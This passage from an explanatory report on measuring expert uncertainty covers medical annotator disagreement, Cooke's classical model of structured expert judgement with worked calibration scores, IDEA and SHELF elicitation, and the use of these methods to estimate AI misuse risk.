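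2. Copy these networks and train the copies further on the experts' votes, so that a case with a four-to-two vote has a target of 67%. A copy that gives probability p adds p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The average over the copies estimates how ambiguous the case is.
3. Add the two numbers.

Suppose three networks give a blood sample a 60%, 80% and 100% chance of being positive. The variance of these numbers is 0.027. If their copies give 50%, 60% and 70%, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.233. The total is 0.26, and nearly all of it comes from ambiguity.

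The researchers then removed cases, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly performance on the rest improved. They compared the result with an ideal method, which would remove all the mistakes first. The table gives the shortfall from that ideal, so lower is better. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Best method without votes | Networks trained on votes | Reduction | Experts' own votes on each case |
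|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting clumping in blood-typing samples | 4.00 | 2.18 | 46% | 2.37 |
| Outlining lung nodules | 2.63 | 2.44 | 7% | 1.38 |
| Outlining parts of the optic nerve | 9.72 | 6.45 | 34% | 6.27 |
| Answering biomedical questions | 110.32 | 100.85 | 9% | 66.11 |

Khalin and colleagues themselves report reductions of 50%, 7%, 49% and 9% relative to the same calculation on the first set of networks alone, which was not always the best alternative.

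The last column shows what a system could achieve if experts voted on every new case, which would defeat the purpose of having the AI. On the biomedical questions, the trained networks gained only a small part of that benefit. They had just 450 questions to learn from, each answered by two experts.

Six experts judged each blood sample, and they could choose among five answers, including uncertain ones. The largest gain came on this task, where experts could state their own doubt, so disagreement among them may not explain all of the gain.

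### Does a split vote mean an ambiguous case?

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with the majority opinion of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Carelessness among the five would not explain why new readers also had trouble with those X-rays, so the splits mostly reflected something about the X-rays themselves.

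Mixing clear and contested cases can also hide an AI's weaknesses. For tubes and other medical devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists scored far higher than the AI models on unanimous cases, but the models scored slightly higher on cases split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

Disagreement can also come from differences in skill. When Khalin and colleagues estimated ambiguity from one blood-typing expert's answers at a time, the shortfall was 2.49 with the most accurate expert and 6.64 with the least accurate. Four of the six experts gave worse results than the first set of networks did without any expert (4.28). Adding experts helped if they were of average skill, but the best group contained only the three most accurate. A project that can collect six opinions per case may do better with three good experts.

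Experts may also disagree because they follow different conventions. One radiologist may call an X-ray abnormal because of a harmless old scar that another ignores. Both can be certain, but their split votes make the case look ambiguous. The specialist panel in the chest X-ray study called far fewer patients abnormal than the participants did, which suggests that the gap came more from different standards than from doubt.

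Missing information seems to be another major cause of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgments of whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. The physicians judging the answers disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

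This is weak evidence against the idea that disagreement measures ambiguity, because the physicians graded a chatbot's answers rather than diagnosing patients. Two physicians who both know the evidence is unclear can easily agree that a chatbot should have admitted it. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and 94.1% of cases had just two graders, so a single unusual opinion counted as a split.

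The study still affects what a designer should do about a split vote. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most contested skin cases for Stutz and colleagues blamed most of the disagreement on missing information and inconclusive images, and little on annotators' mistakes. Stutz and colleagues call such doubt inherent, since the annotators had only the photographs and a few facts about the patient. Borgohain and Mariathas call doubt from missing information reducible, because someone could supply it. Khalin and colleagues treat all disagreement as irreducible. Their method may still flag the right cases, but a second photograph or a question to the patient might settle some of them.

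### When experts agree and are wrong

A more serious problem is that experts can make the same mistake. If six experts all overlook the same tumour, their votes are unanimous, and networks trained on those votes learn to make confident predictions in such cases.

To detect a shared mistake, researchers need a reference standard other than the experts' opinion. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) used magnified photographs of skin growths, most of which had been diagnosed by examining tissue under a microscope. They trained 25 networks and found that all of them got the same 823 images wrong, when chance would have produced at most three such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had got right.

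The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 152 of the difficult images, and it was wrong on 107 of them. On the easier images it was wrong on 25 of 74. The majority called 18 of 58 difficult melanomas ordinary moles. A network trained on the majority labels would have learned to miss these cancers, and soft labels would still have put more weight on the harmless diagnosis.

Disagreement gave some warning that an image was difficult. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement was 0.275 on the difficult images and 0.456 on the easier ones. A system that sent cases with split votes for further tests would have caught some of the errors, but not those on which the dermatologists agreed.

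Cino and colleagues chose images that every network had got wrong, so shared errors are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. Poor image quality explains some of these errors. But these are the cases in which the AI's answer and the doctor's are most likely to seem to confirm each other, and formulas that treat the two answers as independent evidence would give the combined answer even more confidence.

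### Compared with asking for a number

| Form of doubt | Effort | Information lost | Fit with clinical routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in a report | None for the radiologist, but somebody has to extract and interpret the phrases | The exact probability, and what this radiologist means by the word | Already there |
| Ranked diagnoses | Little for a dermatologist who already writes a list | How far the first diagnosis is ahead of the second | Good where several diagnoses compete |
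| Experts' votes | Several experts for every case | Each expert's own doubt, and any mistake they share | Poor for daily cases, practical for a training set |
| Numerical probability | A number for every finding | Why the expert is unsure | An extra step, and physicians seldom use numbers |

A number is easier to score and correct than a phrase, but people can mean different things by the same number, as the dermatologists' discarded confidence values show. A designer could recalibrate either form if each person had judged enough cases with known answers. If each person has judged only a few, a short list of phrases has the advantage of fewer values to check.

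A hospital could also print a probability range beside each phrase, as on the slider in the chest X-ray study. Radiologists could keep dictating words, and doctors who read "possibly" would no longer have to guess whether it means 5% or 80%. The hospital would still have to check how often the finding is present when its radiologists use each phrase, because that frequency could fall outside the printed range.

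## Testing experts on questions from their own field

Checking what a radiologist means by "possibly" requires many patients whose true condition later becomes known. Some experts answer questions that have no such record, such as how much an invasive fish will cost the Great Lakes, or how far a chatbot helps a criminal gang to write malware. Structured expert judgement, a family of methods for such questions, grew out of American nuclear safety studies in the 1970s. In its best-known version, the analyst also asks each expert about quantities from the same field whose true values the expert doesn't know but the analyst does, or soon will. These test questions serve the same purpose as known-answer items on an annotation platform, but there are usually only about ten of them.

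### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed this version in the late 1980s. As Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. For every question, each expert gives a 5% value, a 50% value and a 95% value. The expert thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the middle number, and 90% likely to lie between the outer two.
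2. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many true values fell into each range on the test questions, and turns the counts into a calibration score.
3. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
4. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.
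5. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

Suppose an overconfident expert answers ten test questions. Her four ranges should contain 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values, but they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. For each range, the analyst takes the share of true values that fell into it (s) and the share that should have (p), and calculates:

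T = 2 × 10 × sum of s × ln(s / p)

T = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 15.0

T is zero if the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a T at least this large by chance. Using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, this probability is about 0.002. A higher score is better, unlike with calibration error.

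| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| Close to calibrated | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| Ranges probably too wide | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| Estimates mostly too low | 0, 2, 6, 2 | 0.12 |

A ten-question test can detect gross overconfidence but penalizes other faults only lightly. An expert whose ranges are far too wide still scores 0.55, because all ten true values would fall between even a perfectly calibrated expert's outer numbers 35% of the time. The score also depends on the number of questions. If the overconfident expert showed the same pattern over twenty questions, her score would fall to about 0.000001.

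The analyst calculates the information score by summing p × ln(p / r) over the four ranges, where r is the share of the whole span that each range covers. Suppose the answer to a question could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The overconfident expert says 40, 50 and 60, and a colleague from the second row of the table says 20, 50 and 80. Their information scores are 1.15 and 0.23. If they answer every question this way, their weights are in the ratio 0.002 × 1.15 to 0.83 × 0.23, and the overconfident expert gets about 1% of the total. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by a factor of about three.

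The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting weighted average on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose average scores best. This can exclude nearly every expert. In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the version with one fixed weight per expert relied on a single person.

The 33 panels included 320 established specialists who had answered all their test questions, which were about their own subjects. Only 87 scored above 0.05. About 304 should have done so if all of them had been calibrated and the test questions had been unrelated to one another. A third of the 320 scored below 0.0001.

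### Can an expert cheat?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. With ten questions, an expert who knows nothing could score well by giving an absurdly low middle value and an enormous 95% value on five questions, and doing the opposite on the other five. Her four ranges would then contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 true values, for a respectable score of 0.55. Anyone who read her answers would notice, but the formula uses only the totals. Colson and Cooke call the rule "asymptotically" proper, meaning that honest reporting is the best strategy over a large set of questions.

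An alternative is to score each answer with a proper scoring rule and add up the scores. Cooke objects that an expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether it lands heads 50 times or 100 times. That is true, but an expert who had noticed that the coin was biased would get a better total, so the totals still rank the two experts correctly. For operators who answer many yes/no questions, the summed score seems the safer choice.

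### Do ten questions predict the eleventh?

Weights fitted to ten questions will look good on those same ten. Clemen also asked whether they help on new questions, which Cooke (2008) called the most important issue Clemen had raised. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the target questions, so they set aside some of the test questions, fit the weights to the rest and check how well the weighted average does on the ones they set aside.

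Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would win at least nine about one time in five.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, use a coin to show that hiding one question at a time somewhat biases the test against performance weights. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads on half the tosses, so the experts deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If the analyst hides one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails. This gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the weighted average gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. Hiding a head has the opposite effect, so the expert who is wrong about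 the hidden toss always gets more weight.

Colson and Cooke instead hid about a fifth of the questions at a time, in every possible combination, though this must suffer from the same bias to some extent. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts. The last column of the table divides the performance-weighted average's score by the equally weighted average's score, where the score is calibration times information.

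| Analysis | Studies | Performance weights better | Typical ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question hidden | 14 | 9 | – |
| Colson and Cooke, no questions hidden | 33 | 32 | 3.36 |
| Colson and Cooke, a fifth hidden | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, a fifth hidden | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

Much of the apparent advantage disappears on hidden questions, but 42 out of 49 is very unlikely to be luck. The remaining gain comes from narrower ranges. On hidden questions in the 49 studies, performance weights scored lower on calibration than equal weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weights had about twice the information, which means their ranges were roughly half as wide. Someone who mainly wants ranges that are wide enough could reasonably stay with equal weights.

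These comparisons also judge the method by its own formula, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises as likely to favour it. Another test is how close the middle estimate comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted estimate was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions of hidden questions. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than the number of predictions suggests, because they all came from rearranging the same 62 studies.

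Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ by more than luck would explain. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 panels. It did in 20. I find this result the most persuasive, but if a panel's test questions are closely related, an expert who is wrong about one will be wrong about most of them, and will look persistently bad because of a single mistake.

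The weights in any one study may still be unreliable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions the analysts hid. Cooke, who devised the method, also took part in both of the favourable analyses.

### Salmonella in ground beef

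Cooke and colleagues describe a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention panel of 48 experts on how food spreads disease. For one of the 14 test questions, the experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors took in 2016 had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533.

The analysts got much closer by combining the experts' whole distributions and then taking the median. A few very high guesses raise an average but hardly move the median. Equal weights and performance weights both gave results close to 200.

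The same held across a wider set of 570 test questions. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the distributions, which requires no test questions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%, and the analysts seem to have set those weights using the same questions that were being predicted.

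### Talking it over: IDEA and SHELF

The two main alternatives rely on discussion. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert studies the question and answers alone. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator and answer again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and the experts don't have to agree (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

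IDEA tries to reduce overconfidence by changing how the question is asked. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. An expert who is only 60% sure of the range that comes naturally can say so, instead of having to produce a 90% range, and the analyst can widen it afterwards. This helps only to the extent that the 60% is accurate.

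SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce one distribution for the whole group. The experts first make private judgements, then discuss their differences with a facilitator, and finally agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would reasonably believe. The facilitator asks for the extremes before the middle, so that people don't start from a best guess and set the extremes too close to it.

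Neither procedure needs test questions, so both are easier to set up. But discussion can lead a group to agree on a mistake, which nobody would discover without test questions. The methods can also be combined, for example by adding test questions and performance weights to IDEA.

### Estimating the risks of AI

Researchers have begun to use these methods on a small scale for AI risk. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. For each estimate, they saw the hardest exercise the model could solve from Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks. The baseline was a 25% chance of success without a model. Seven experts answered every question, working in two groups that followed the IDEA steps, with 15 minutes for each exercise.

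The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The two groups' estimates diverged. On the fourth exercise, the final estimates in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both in the other were 33%. The first group thought that a model able to solve such exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that real malware development was too messy to predict much about it from the exercises. One member of the first group moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion. If the researchers had run only one group, its members' agreement would have seemed to show that they knew the answer. The published procedure includes no test questions that could have shown which group to believe.

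In a larger project that followed, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and had nine experts give two rounds of estimates for one of them (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). The experts varied greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty, and test questions might help in such cases. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), mentions simple calibration exercises and experienced forecasters who questioned the experts' reasons, but the project gave every expert equal weight. The time required may be one reason, since a single risk model took up to a month of each expert's part-time work.

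Researchers have also used test questions to weight AI models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) weighted seven language models by their answers to a fifth of the questions in a hard multiple-choice test. On the remaining questions, the weighted combination was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for equal weights and 88.0% for the best single model. Zheng and Zhang call their weights Cooke-style, but they add up a proper score for each answer, which Cooke advises against.

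None of these projects tests operators of AI systems, such as annotators, reviewers or clinicians. There is little sign that anyone has applied the classical model, IDEA or SHELF to them, though a study may exist. These methods suit a handful of experts who estimate a few important quantities. An annotation platform that collects thousands of yes/no answers can measure its annotators more directly.

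### What makes a good test question

General-knowledge questions can't replace questions from an expert's own field. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their answers don't predict how well they do in their own field. But the paper on material flows describes an experiment in which teachers at a training institution clearly outscored their students on technical questions.

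A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes provides a good example of test questions. Nine experts estimated 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as commercial fish catches and spending on sport fishing. The target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought in foreign species. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. But the test covered only part of the task, because an expert could know the fishing industry well and still be poor at judging what the lakes would be like without the foreign species.

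Future events make better test questions than past ones, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), presumably because experts can't look up or partly remember the answers. But often only past events are available. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used historical price changes to test experts who were predicting future ones.

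The questions should also be as hard as the real ones. The analyst can avoid the kind of trick questions that quiz writers pick by listing all the suitable quantities and drawing from the list at random.

Test questions about the same thing carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If an expert forecasts unemployment in ten regions and a recession hits all of them, she may miss ten times because of one event that nobody foresaw. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that, with such overlap, up to 68% of them scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. It also estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies carried the information of only 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If the overconfident expert's ten questions carried the information of six, her T would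 shrink from 15.0 to 9.0, and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03. Overlap may also explain some of the very low scores in the 33 panels.

### When the answer comes late or never

If the answer will not be known until later, the analyst can save the experts' estimates and score them then, as the Great Lakes researchers did. In medicine, this works best if the answer becomes known for every patient, not only for the most suspicious cases.

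An expert's reputation is a poor substitute for a test of their performance. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

When a question's answer will never be known, the analyst has to test the expert on related questions that do have known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) sets out this approach for panels of language models that estimate risks in place of human experts. It requires a panel to be accurate and calibrated on such questions, and to change its estimates sensibly when it gets more evidence. The panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of hacking tasks. With the best models, the predictions were typically off by about five percentage points. When the panels were not given the names of the agents and tasks, their predictions were little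 better than noise. The ranges that the panels called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust an estimator, human or not, but passing is weaker evidence that the estimator is reliable. The two groups in the malware pilot could have predicted hacking scores equally well and still disagreed, because their dispute was about what those scores mean for real attacks. A better test would also require experts to judge what scores mean for real tasks. Murray and colleagues recommend more uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI. An analyst could ask the experts to predict the result of such a study before its publication.
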